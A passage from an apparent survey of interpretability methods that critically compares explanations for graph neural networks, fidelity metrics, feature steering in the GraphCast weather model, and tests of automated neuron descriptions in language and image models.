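*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) had already generated graphs by running a network, but it looked for graphs with a high class score instead of graphs that match a hidden feature. It trains a second network to add one edge at a time. The reward for each step depends on the class probability of the current graph and the average class probability of ten random completions of it. Breaking a rule, such as by giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows, lowers the reward, and XGNN undoes any step whose total reward is negative.

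On MUTAG, the small set of molecules, XGNN's graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO₂, while its graphs for the other class often contained chlorine. But when Yuan and colleagues started the search from different atoms, XGNN also found graphs with chlorine that the network classified as mutagenic. They interpret this as a limitation of the network. It also shows that a few high-scoring graphs can be misleading.

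A network trained on their artificial dataset learned to separate graphs with cycles from graphs without. The graphs XGNN generated for the first class always contained cycles, and those for the second never did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the network very likely detects cycles. But the dataset's graphs with cycles are grids, rings, wheels and circular ladders, where every node has at least two neighbours. The others are stars, paths and trees, which always have nodes with only one neighbour. The network receives each node's number of neighbours as input, so it could tell the classes apart by detecting nodes with only one. Running it on a ring with one extra node attached would help to distinguish these explanations, because that graph has both a cycle and a node with only one neighbour.

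Yuan and colleagues warn that XGNN's molecules may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule XGNN applies. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested this on Mutagen by generating 20 graphs of up to six atoms for each class. Only one of the 40 occurred in the dataset, a very common fragment made up of a carbon with two carbon neighbours and one hydrogen. On average, the largest part that each of the others shared with a real molecule was about 60% of the graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also object that XGNN assumes a single pattern can explain each class, when several causes can lead to the same answer.

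In the DISCERN experiments, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues adapted XGNN to search for activation rules with the same budget of 5,000 runs of the network. The graphs it produced were hardly closer to the rules than random graphs, with distances on Mutagen of 4.46 to 4.61, compared with 4.63 for random graphs. The share of each graph found in a real one was between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas it is always 1 for mined fragments.

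How realistic a graph must be depends on its purpose. A single graph without nitrogen that activates a component refutes the claim that the component detects only nitro groups. This holds even if the graph is an impossible molecule, because the network processes it with the same weights. But an impossible molecule doesn't show that the description is wrong for any real one, and a chemist can't learn anything about mutagenicity from it. Refuting a description limited to "molecules like those in the dataset" requires a realistic counterexample.

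### Trimming a typical graph

Kamal and colleagues try to get realistic graphs by starting from real ones. They take the ego-graphs of all nodes that satisfy a rule, find the most typical one, and remove the parts that don't help it match the rule.

The most typical graph is the median, which has the smallest average distance to the others. The distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Each graph's nodes share a total weight of 1, and the method looks for the cheapest way to move the weight from one graph to the other. The plan $\pi$ specifies how much weight $\pi_{ij}$ goes from node $i$ of the first graph to node $j$ of the second, and the distance is

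$$\min_\pi \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[(1-\alpha)\, d(a_i,b_j) + \alpha\,\big|C_1(i,k)-C_2(j,l)\big|\Big]\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

The first term penalizes matching nodes with different labels. $C_1$ and $C_2$ contain shortest-path lengths, so the second term penalizes matching two nodes that are, say, two steps apart to two that are four steps apart. Together, the terms give the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which is zero only if the nodes correspond one to one with the same labels and path lengths.

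Optimal transport can also produce an average graph, but Kamal and colleagues rejected it. The method requires choosing the number of nodes in advance, doesn't work with discrete labels such as chemical elements, and can produce unrealistic graphs, whereas a median is always one of the original graphs.

Comparing every pair of graphs takes too long, so the method approximates the median by finding the median of a smaller selection. It picks one graph at random and then keeps adding others, being more likely to pick those far from the ones already chosen, until the next choice is practically identical to one of them. For one Mutagen rule with 3,490 supporting graphs, the selection stopped at 1,239, and the computation took almost 60% less time. For rules with more than 10,000 graphs, less than 10% of the graphs were enough.

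For that Mutagen rule, the distance between the true median and the approximate one was 0.8, which Kamal and colleagues concede seems large. They suggest that the approximate median may represent the set better because the selection removes duplicates, and the true median occurs nine times. But removing duplicates changes what "typical" means, since a shape that occurs a thousand times then counts no more than one that occurs once.

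The approximate median also lacked a nitrogen atom that the true median had, which is a serious difference for mutagenicity. This may be partly due to setting $\alpha = 0.9$, which gives structure nine times the weight of labels, so replacing nitrogen with carbon carries only a small penalty.

The second stage, trimming, removes one node at a time. Kamal and colleagues try every removal, make the one that gives the highest cosine with the rule, and stop when no removal raises it. For one Aids rule, trimming raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. If all active components had the same value and included every component of the rule, these cosines would mean that the rule's components went from 23% to 42% of the active ones.

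Kamal and colleagues write that the final graph fully embeds in the rule's region, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The median comes from a node that satisfies the rule, so it starts in or very near the region. It may not start exactly inside because cutting the ego-graph out of its molecule changes the degrees of its outermost nodes. Trimming can then move it out of the region. As the earlier table shows, an embedding with only five of the six named components active can have a much higher cosine than one with all 20 components active. Allowing only removals that leave every named component above zero would fix this.

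The five-atom ring might also mislead a reader, since a GCN can't distinguish a ring of five carbons from one of six or seven.

Kamal and colleagues applied the method to all 60 Aids rules but report the improvement for only one. They give no overall comparison with DISCERN, so it is unclear how much less closely the graphs match the rule as a result of being more realistic. They suggest starting a DISCERN search from the median, so that the search could add nodes and edges as well as remove them.

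### Newer generators

Recent methods are designed to learn what realistic graphs look like instead of relying on a few handwritten rules. Yue and colleagues show why a high class score and a similar embedding aren't enough to establish that a graph is realistic. They give two graphs for MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, one with nearly every possible edge and one that is almost a simple chain. The network assigned each graph a probability of nearly 100% for that class, and each graph's embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the class average.

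The GIN-Graph method trains a generator against a second network trained to distinguish its graphs from real ones, while also rewarding a high class score. It then rejects graphs whose ratio of edges to nodes is more than three standard deviations from the class average. It scores the remaining graphs by combining class probability, similarity of embeddings and this ratio. For mutagenic molecules, the best 100 graphs averaged 0.876, compared with 0.417 for an earlier generator, GNNInterpreter. A third of this score depends only on the number of edges per node, so a high score can't show that the molecules are chemically possible. Neither method recovered both NO₂ and NH₂.

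GIN-Graph can also remove nodes that the network doesn't need from the training graphs, so that small patterns stand out. On MUTAG, this sometimes broke the carbon rings and produced explanations without a realistic chemical structure.

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) names D4Explainer and GenGraphEx as two other generators designed to stay close to the data. In *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, Das and Heindorf (2025) compare D4Explainer and XGNN with their own method, DiGNNExplainer. It trains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into graphs like those in the dataset, and generates 1,536 candidates. It runs the network being explained only after generating them, to pick the candidate with the highest score for each class.

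On MUTAG, the graphs DiGNNExplainer chose had an average class probability of 1.0, compared with 0.952 for XGNN and 0.433 for D4Explainer. The results for realism were mixed. Das and Heindorf measure how much the generated graphs differ from real ones in several statistics, where 0 means no difference. DiGNNExplainer scored 0 for clustering, compared with 0.853 for XGNN. The two were nearly equal for degrees, at 0.213 and 0.216, but DiGNNExplainer was much worse for the spectrum, which reflects a graph's overall shape, at 1.042 against 0.080. Das and Heindorf also treat MUTAG as having a single type of node, so none of these figures measures which kinds of atoms are bonded to each other.

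DiGNNExplainer took 6,910 seconds on MUTAG, while XGNN took 27. Nearly all of that time went into training the diffusion models, and choosing among the candidates took less than a second. These newer methods all explain classes, but the same candidates could be reused for every activation rule, so the generator would need training only once. For each rule, we would keep the candidates in which all of the rule's components are active at some node. But a rule that few molecules satisfy might have no match among 1,536 candidates, and unlike DISCERN, this method can't improve a candidate that almost matches.

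## Whether a described feature affects the network's decision

A network can have a feature without using it. If the next layer multiplied component 1 of the hand-worked layer by zero, the component would still be active at the same atoms, and a correct description of it would still be correct, but the network's answers would not depend on it.

A component with a high value plays a role in the decision only if later layers give it some weight, although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that such a component does play a role. INSIDE-GNN favours components that are active mainly in graphs of one class, which makes a link to the decision likely. But suppose a network predicted mutagenicity from nitro groups alone. A neuron that responded to the carbon beside each nitro group would also be active mainly in the predicted mutagens, whether or not the output used it.

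WRAcc can't be used to tell whether a feature affects the network's decision, because it only measures how well a description matches the feature's activations. Testing that requires changing something and checking whether the network's answer changes.

### Removing a part, or keeping only that part

The usual test changes the input graph. An explanation picks out part of each graph $g_i$, called the mask $m_i$. Let $y_i$ be the class the network gives to the whole graph, and $f(g)_{y_i}$ the probability it gives that class when it runs on a graph $g$. Three averages over $N$ graphs then describe the explanation:

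$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(g_i)_{y_i} - f(g_i \setminus m_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

$$\text{Infidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(g_i)_{y_i} - f(m_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|g_i|}\Big)$$

Fidelity is the drop in the predicted probability when the part of the graph selected by the explanation is removed, and infidelity is the drop when everything else is removed. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. A good explanation has high fidelity, low infidelity and a sparsity close to 1.

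For example, suppose a network gives a molecule of 20 atoms and 20 bonds a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and the mask is a nitro group. Without the nitro group, the probability is 0.30, so the fidelity is 0.60. With only the nitro group, the probability is 0.75, so the infidelity is 0.15. The mask contains 3 nodes, 2 edges and 3 labels, which are 8 of the molecule's 60 elements, so the sparsity is 1 − 8/60 = 0.87.

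A second version of fidelity and infidelity counts changed answers instead of measuring changes in probability. In the example, removing the nitro group changes the answer and keeping only the nitro group doesn't, so fidelity is 1 and infidelity is 0. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the two measures Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, and notes that the probability version is more sensitive. But in the probability version, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. A drop of 0.3 in one graph and a rise of 0.3 in another average to zero, the same as a perfect infidelity score.

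### Rules and readable graphs on Mutagen

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues test an activation rule this way by using the nodes that satisfy it, with all their edges, as the mask. For the readable version, they search the molecule for the graph that DISCERN built for the rule and use the matching part as the mask. They compare both with methods that explain one prediction at a time. GNNExplainer learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, to preserve the network's prediction with as little of the graph as possible. PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues introduced along with BA2, trains a second network to produce such weights.

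| Mask, on Mutagen | Fidelity | Infidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rules | 0.582 | 0.237 | 0.731 |
| DISCERN, relative cross-entropy | 0.366 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 0.360 | 0.196 | 0.742 |
| DISCERN, cosine | 0.319 | 0.290 | 0.741 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.177 | 0.140 | 0.505 |
| PGExplainer | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.515 |

(The sparsity of 0.195 in the second row is probably a misprint, since it repeats the infidelity beside it.)

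The readable graphs keep only 55 to 63% of the rules' fidelity. A likely reason is that a rule can hold in many different surroundings, while its readable graph shows a single arrangement of a few atoms. Where the rule holds for some other reason, the graph misses the atoms responsible. The graphs' size doesn't explain the loss, because two of the three sets cover about as much of each molecule as the rules do.

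Part of the loss may come from how the masks were chosen. Several rules usually hold in a molecule, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use whichever one gives the highest fidelity. For the generated graphs, they use the one with the best balance of fidelity and infidelity, which lowers fidelity somewhat. Fidelity minus infidelity, which partly corrects for this, is 0.345 for the rules and 0.171 for the best of the generated graphs, so about half is still lost.

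The cosine graphs' embeddings came closest to the rules, but the graphs score 0.029 on that combined measure, slightly below GNNExplainer's 0.037. Evidently, a graph that matches a rule more closely doesn't necessarily account for more of the decision.

Part of the rules' lead over GNNExplainer also comes from choosing the best mask for each molecule from up to 60 rules. Even arbitrary rules would score fairly well if chosen this way. A fair control would be the best of an equal number of random masks of the same size, which the papers don't report. The lead also depends on mask size. It shrinks from more than three to one to about three to two when every method may remove only ten edges, with a fidelity of 0.458 for the rules and 0.293 for GNNExplainer.

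GNNExplainer does better than the rules on infidelity. Keeping only the part of each molecule that a rule picks out changes the network's answer for 29% of the Mutagen molecules, compared with 14% for GNNExplainer's masks. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues conclude that one rule isn't enough to classify a graph, and that explaining a decision requires combinations of rules. They say they have not studied how the network combines its features.

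That reading is plausible, since a network with 20 components per layer is unlikely to base its decision on one small set of them. But GNNExplainer's masks keep about half of each graph, while the rules keep about a quarter. When both are limited to ten edges, GNNExplainer's infidelity doubles to 0.282, compared with 0.329 for the rules. Some of the remaining gap could be because each rule was chosen for its fidelity, without regard to infidelity.

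### What remains after a deletion

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that fidelity rests on the assumption that removing key parts of a graph will change the network's decision, which isn't always true. Removing a nitro group can make a toxic molecule harmless, but removing atoms from a harmless molecule rarely makes it toxic. Likewise, deleting parts of a cycle can't turn it into a house, because the house's triangle needs an extra edge. An explanation of "harmless" or "cycle" could therefore be entirely correct and still have a fidelity of zero.

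There is a different problem in their own results on Mutagen. Removing the atoms that a rule picks out changed the network's answer from harmless to mutagenic for 89% of the molecules it had classified as harmless, compared with 80% in the other direction. A few harmless molecules may contain protective groups whose loss would make them mutagenic, but it is implausible that nearly nine in ten do.

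On BA2, with masks limited to five edges, the network's prediction changed from cycle to house for 84% of the cycle graphs, even though none of the masked graphs could have contained a house. Either the network detects something other than houses, or its predictions become unreliable when edges are missing.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network's answer may change because the edited graph is unlike those it was trained on. A nitro group has two bonds, so keeping only that group gives the network a graph far smaller than any molecule in its training data. *GInX-Eval* (2023) makes the same point about removing part of a graph. The answer may change because the remaining graph is unfamiliar, even if the missing part was unimportant.

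The AIDS results seem to be an example of this. All five ways of turning INSIDE-GNN's rules into masks changed the network's answer for exactly 80.6% of graphs when only the mask was kept, and so did several masks from other methods. About 80% of the graphs belong to the larger class. The simplest explanation is that the network puts almost any small fragment in the smaller class. If so, the infidelity score depends little on which atoms the mask contains.

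The rules' infidelity of 0 on BA2 is just as uninformative. Their sparsity is 0.002, so the masks keep almost the whole graph, and keeping the whole graph can't change the network's prediction.

One remedy is to retrain the network on graphs with parts missing, as *GInX-Eval* does. But retraining produces a different network. If the retrained network does badly without the nitro groups, those groups contain information about the class, but the original network may have relied on something else. Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining because the network under study is fixed, and instead propose fidelity measures designed to withstand the shift in the data. They also distinguish explaining a task from explaining a classifier, since a classifier that ignores its input has a trivial explanation however hard the task is.

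Whether an edge appears to matter in a GCN can depend on how it is removed. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge, which changes the degrees of the nodes it joined, from blocking the message along it, which leaves the degrees alone. In the nitro group of the hand-worked layer, deleting the bond between the nitrogen and the carbon reduces the nitrogen's $d$ from 4 to 3, and component 1 falls from 0.21 to 0.15. Blocking the carbon's message leaves component 1 at 0.21, because that component gives carbon no weight.

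Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much this affects fidelity scores. They ranked each graph's edges by importance twice, once by deleting edges and once by blocking messages, then scored both rankings under both kinds of removal. In nine of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better than the other under the kind of removal used to build it. For GINs, which don't divide by degrees, the two kinds of removal agreed apart from rounding errors, as expected.

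The same paper gives reasons to be cautious about judging other methods against GNNExplainer. Running GNNExplainer again on the same graph often produced a quite different ranking of the edges. In seven of the 11 combinations, its rankings also scored differently under the two kinds of removal. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' networks are GCNs, so their comparison with GNNExplainer could well depend on which kind of removal they used.

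Di Mauro and colleagues conclude that a high score means only that the output is sensitive to that particular change. It doesn't establish what causes mutagenicity in real molecules. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a hidden feature, because removing an atom removes every feature the network computes there, including those outside the rule.

### Scoring the subgraphs that people see

GLGExplainer, an older method of the same kind, also has the problem that Geng and colleagues found in GraphTrail. Both methods calculate fidelity from their abstract concepts, but people see only the subgraphs that illustrate those concepts.

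"Fidelity" here means agreement with the network's answers on complete graphs, with nothing removed. LogicXGNN's creators propose calculating it from the final subgraphs and rules, and call the result data-grounded fidelity:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb{1}[\,r(G) = y(G)\,]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

The sums run over the test graphs. $y(G)$ is the class the network predicts, $r(G)$ is the class whose rule the graph satisfies, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A graph that satisfies the rules of both classes, or of neither, counts as a mismatch. The weights $w$ make each graph in the smaller class count more.

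| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
| BBBP | 52.5% | No rules | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB | 53.5% | 0% | 66.7% | 35.4% | 74.2% |

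BAMultiShapes is an artificial dataset with houses, wheels and grids, and NCI1 contains molecules labelled by anticancer activity.

(The less favourable account of GraphTrail on Mutagenicity given earlier comes from the paper's introduction. According to the paper's tables, 66% is the score for the subgraphs, not the concepts, and 62% of the subgraphs are fragments that occur in the data.)

GraphTrail's fall from 97.2% to 50.0% on BBBP is the most striking. None of its subgraphs for BBBP was a valid fragment, so no molecule matched them. The rules therefore put every molecule in the same class, which scores 50% when the classes are weighted equally.

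The drawings were useless because of a bug in GraphTrail's code. When it draws a subgraph, the code matches atom labels to nodes by their position in a list, although the two lists can be in different orders. A comment in the code marks this step as incorrect. The concept score may therefore have fairly measured how well the internal rules matched the network. Still, Geng and colleagues are right that a reader who relies on the drawings needs a score for the drawings.

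The comparison somewhat favours LogicXGNN. The older methods must find an exact copy of their subgraph in the molecule, while LogicXGNN can also use general conditions, such as "exactly one oxygen in this position". Geng and colleagues also report its best result across several rule sizes. Still, its leads of 15 points on Mutagenicity and 35 on BBBP are probably too large to come only from picking the best rule size.

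Data-grounded fidelity checks the finished explanation against a dataset. It catches bad drawings, which deletion tests on internal rules would miss, but it can't show that the network uses the features in the rules. If all the molecules with a nitro group also had some other group, a rule naming the wrong one would agree with the network just as often.

### Turning a feature up and down in GraphCast

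A more direct test leaves the input alone and changes the feature inside the network. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applies this test to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast is a graph neural network whose nodes are 40,962 points on a mesh covering the Earth. It has 16 layers of message passing and gives each node an embedding of 512 numbers. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current and previous states, and it can take its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

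Single neurons in GraphCast are hard to interpret, so MacMillan and Ouellette used a sparse autoencoder. This small second network learned a dictionary of 4,096 directions, each a vector of 512 numbers, and rebuilt every embedding as a weighted sum of at most 32 of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, and its weight at a node is its activation there. A direction combines neurons, as an activation rule does, but it specifies how much each neuron contributes instead of only which ones are active.

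Some of the features follow the seasons, the time of day or regions of heavy rain. Two track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest the model infers it from the weather, but acknowledge they have shown only a correlation. Any feature that followed the polar seasons closely enough would match the sea ice similarly well. An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also found features with daily and yearly rhythms, although most of its strongest features only marked particular regions.

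To find a feature for tropical cyclones, the researchers compared each feature's activation with maps on which people had marked the storms. The best match, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both missed storms and false alarms. A high score is hard to reach here because only about one node in 10,000 was in a cyclone, so even a low rate of false alarms lowers F1 substantially.

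MacMillan and Ouellette point out that such a feature might merely respond to strong rotation at certain latitudes. To test its effect, they changed its strength in layer 8 during a forecast. If $\alpha$ is the feature's activation at a node and $w$ is its direction, the new embedding is

$$v' = v + \gamma\,\alpha\, w$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the feature is 10% stronger, and the rest of the embedding stays the same, including the part the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

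They started from the weather of 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was about to intensify rapidly, and ran GraphCast for 40 steps, or ten days. They repeated the forecast with seven values of $\gamma$ from −0.5 to 0.5, making the same change at every step. A stronger feature produced a stronger predicted hurricane, with higher winds and lower pressure. The storm kept roughly the same path and still weakened over land, except at $\gamma = 0.5$, where it grew uncontrollably in a physically impossible way. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

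This is much better evidence that the network uses the feature than a match with storm maps, because only the feature changed and the forecast changed with it. It is weaker evidence that "tropical cyclone" is the right description, since strengthening a feature for rotation would presumably strengthen a hurricane too. MacMillan and Ouellette don't report what happens when they change an unrelated feature by the same amount, or when they strengthen feature 3243 in an ordinary storm outside the tropics. The second experiment would help to distinguish the two descriptions, provided the feature is at least weakly active there, because multiplying $\alpha$ has no effect where it is zero.

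The experiment also never switched the feature off. At $\gamma = -0.5$ the feature still had half its strength, so the results don't show whether GraphCast could predict a hurricane without it. Setting $\gamma = -1$ would test that, much as fidelity tests whether a network can still make its prediction without part of a graph.

Changing a network's internals can create hidden states that never occur in normal use, so MacMillan and Ouellette checked the altered forecasts against physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, for example, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward forces on the circulating air. For moderate values of $\gamma$, wind and pressure changed together and preserved this balance. The feature may represent a storm as a coherent physical whole, or the eight layers after the altered one may have corrected an inconsistent change before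 it reached the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette leave this question for future work.

They did not run the same test on the sea-ice features. A natural way to find out whether GraphCast uses the Arctic feature would be to weaken it and see whether the forecast temperatures near the edge of the ice change.

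## How descriptions of neurons fare in language and image models

A neuron in a network that processes photographs or text might respond to almost anything, so no short list of properties or fragments can describe it. Researchers usually describe such neurons in ordinary language, such as "patches of grass near animals". They have tested these descriptions much more thoroughly than descriptions of graph networks.

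### Sentences written from the strongest activations

Early automatic methods for labelling neurons in image networks could only choose from a list of labels that researchers had fixed in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues removed this limit with a method called MILAN, which they present in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). For each neuron, MILAN collects the 15 images that excite it most and marks the regions where it is active. It then searches for the sentence $d$ with the highest value of

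$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of marked regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe those regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. The second term penalises stock phrases. To estimate the two probabilities, the researchers had three people describe the top images for each of about 20,000 neurons, then trained two networks on the descriptions.

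On a scale of similarity in meaning, MILAN's sentences for one network scored 0.38 against what people had written, while the best older method scored 0.24. But those people had looked at the same kind of evidence, the 15 top images. If the images give a false impression of the neuron, MILAN and the people will probably share it. (MILAN can also miss what is in the images. It described a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes.)

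Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has a value, called its activation, at every token. To score an explanation, GPT-4 guessed the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. Each score used ten texts from the training data, five that contained the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random.

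This score compares an explanation only with activations on existing texts, and on only ten of them. Many later systems copied it.

### One neuron, three datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already given reason to distrust top activations. It examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that activated the neuron most differed by source. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date; and in novels, they were about people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

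Each of these patterns would have made a convincing description if the researchers had used only one dataset. Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since the 25 neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

Two annotators read the top ten sentences for individual neurons and for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons in the layer. These sets were mixed with sets of ten random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which kind they were reading. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences isn't evidence that the neuron is special.

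Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT embeds sentences. It gives similar sentences similar embeddings, and each dataset occupies its own region of the embedding space. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any given direction are therefore likely to be close together and to share a topic. That topic depends on the dataset as much as on the direction.

Some meaning did carry over between datasets. For some neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose. About 27% of pairs showed such a trend in the novels, and 23% did in one of the Wikipedia datasets. In 5.9% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in both datasets, about twice the share expected if the datasets were unrelated.

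### False positives and false negatives in GPT-2 XL

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran two tests on the explanations from Bills and colleagues, one of whether a feature is correctly described and one of whether the network uses it. They picked 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose explanations had a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of all the explanations.

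They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that fits the explanation and on no others. A false positive is a text that fits the explanation but leaves the neuron inactive. To look for these, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence, then ran GPT-2 XL on the sentences. A false negative is a text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. To look for these, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked the generated data by hand and found that over 95% of the sentences were valid.

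On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the texts that fit its explanation (the precision), and the explanation fit 50% of the texts that activated the neuron (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0. One neuron, for example, had the explanation "days of the week". It was active for a sentence about a music class on Wednesdays, but not for one about shopping on Thursdays. It was also active for a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

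The recall score may understate the quality of the explanations a little. Huang and colleagues counted any value above zero as active, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest activations, so some of the missed texts may have activated the neuron only weakly. The precision is a clearer problem, because a neuron that is inactive on a third of the texts that fit "days of the week" doesn't detect days of the week.

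Huang and colleagues give an example to show why explanations with a correlation of at least 0.8 did so badly. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so they all fit. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 10,000 contains it, the chance that one of the five does is about one in 2,000. A researcher who runs the network on a sentence containing "2001" finds the mistake at once. Among the 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not indicate a better explanation within this group.

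Their other test changes a neuron's value while the model runs. GPT-2 XL can complete the sentence "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. To test the explanation that a neuron represents years, the researchers run the model on the same sentence with the year 2000 and record the neuron's value. They then run the model on the sentence with 2023, replacing the neuron's value with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They measure the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

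They built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that cover 27% of all the explanations. Since a single neuron might be too small a part of the model to matter, they also swapped groups, from 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons. They chose each group in three ways:

- the neurons whose explanations matched the concept with the highest GPT-4 scores
- the neurons whose values were in fact high on words for the concept and low on other words
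- random neurons

The neurons with matching explanations did about as well as random ones. Only those for numbers did better than random, and even they did far worse than the neurons chosen by their actual values. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons chosen by their values accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layer did contain neurons that carried the concept, and the explanations mostly failed to find them. (The comparison favours the neurons chosen by their values, because the researchers measured those values on the test sentences themselves.)

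Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron changed the answer as expected. Some explanations of single neurons could still be correct, since many neurons may carry the same information and the others can outweigh the one that was changed. But anyone trying to edit the model's knowledge of years would have done about as well picking neurons at random as picking those whose explanations mention "years".

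Some of the trouble came from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of the explanations contained the words "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which might or might not include lasagne. Others had the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest using a language with exact rules instead, such as a programming language. The conditions on degrees and triangles in graph networks already have this advantage, since it is clear which nodes they fit even when they are wrong about the network.

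### Describing what a feature does to the output

Since 2023, some descriptions have begun to cover how a feature affects the model's output as well as what activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use two methods to find these effects in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden layer into scores for each token, and lists the tokens that the feature raises or lowers most. The other forces the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Another language model then turns each list into a description.

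The text that activates a feature can be quite different from the words the feature makes more likely. One feature is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, but it makes words about war more likely. Together, these two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Each description gets an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the model being studied writes text with the feature forced to a high value, then does the same with two other features chosen at random. A second language model has to pick which of the three sets of text matches the description, so guessing would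 succeed a third of the time.

For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions written from top activations passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for the two output methods. The output methods did better on the output test. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, for example, their descriptions passed 56.5% and 54.9% of the time, against 49.2% for top activations. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

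Both tests are lenient, so the figure of 49.2% looks rather poor. A description passes the input test if the two averages differ at all, and a vague description may be enough to tell a feature from two random ones in the output test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also show how much a dataset can miss. They took 1,850 features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma-2 and that a public database listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. They used the output descriptions to write new inputs, which activated 576 of these features, or 31%. This proves that those features weren't dead, but not that they matter in ordinary use, because most of the successful inputs contained only a start-of-text marker and one token, which is hardly normal text.

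### Scores that miss obvious mistakes

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the methods used to check descriptions of neurons. In their example, a neuron is active on pets, and the dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
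| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

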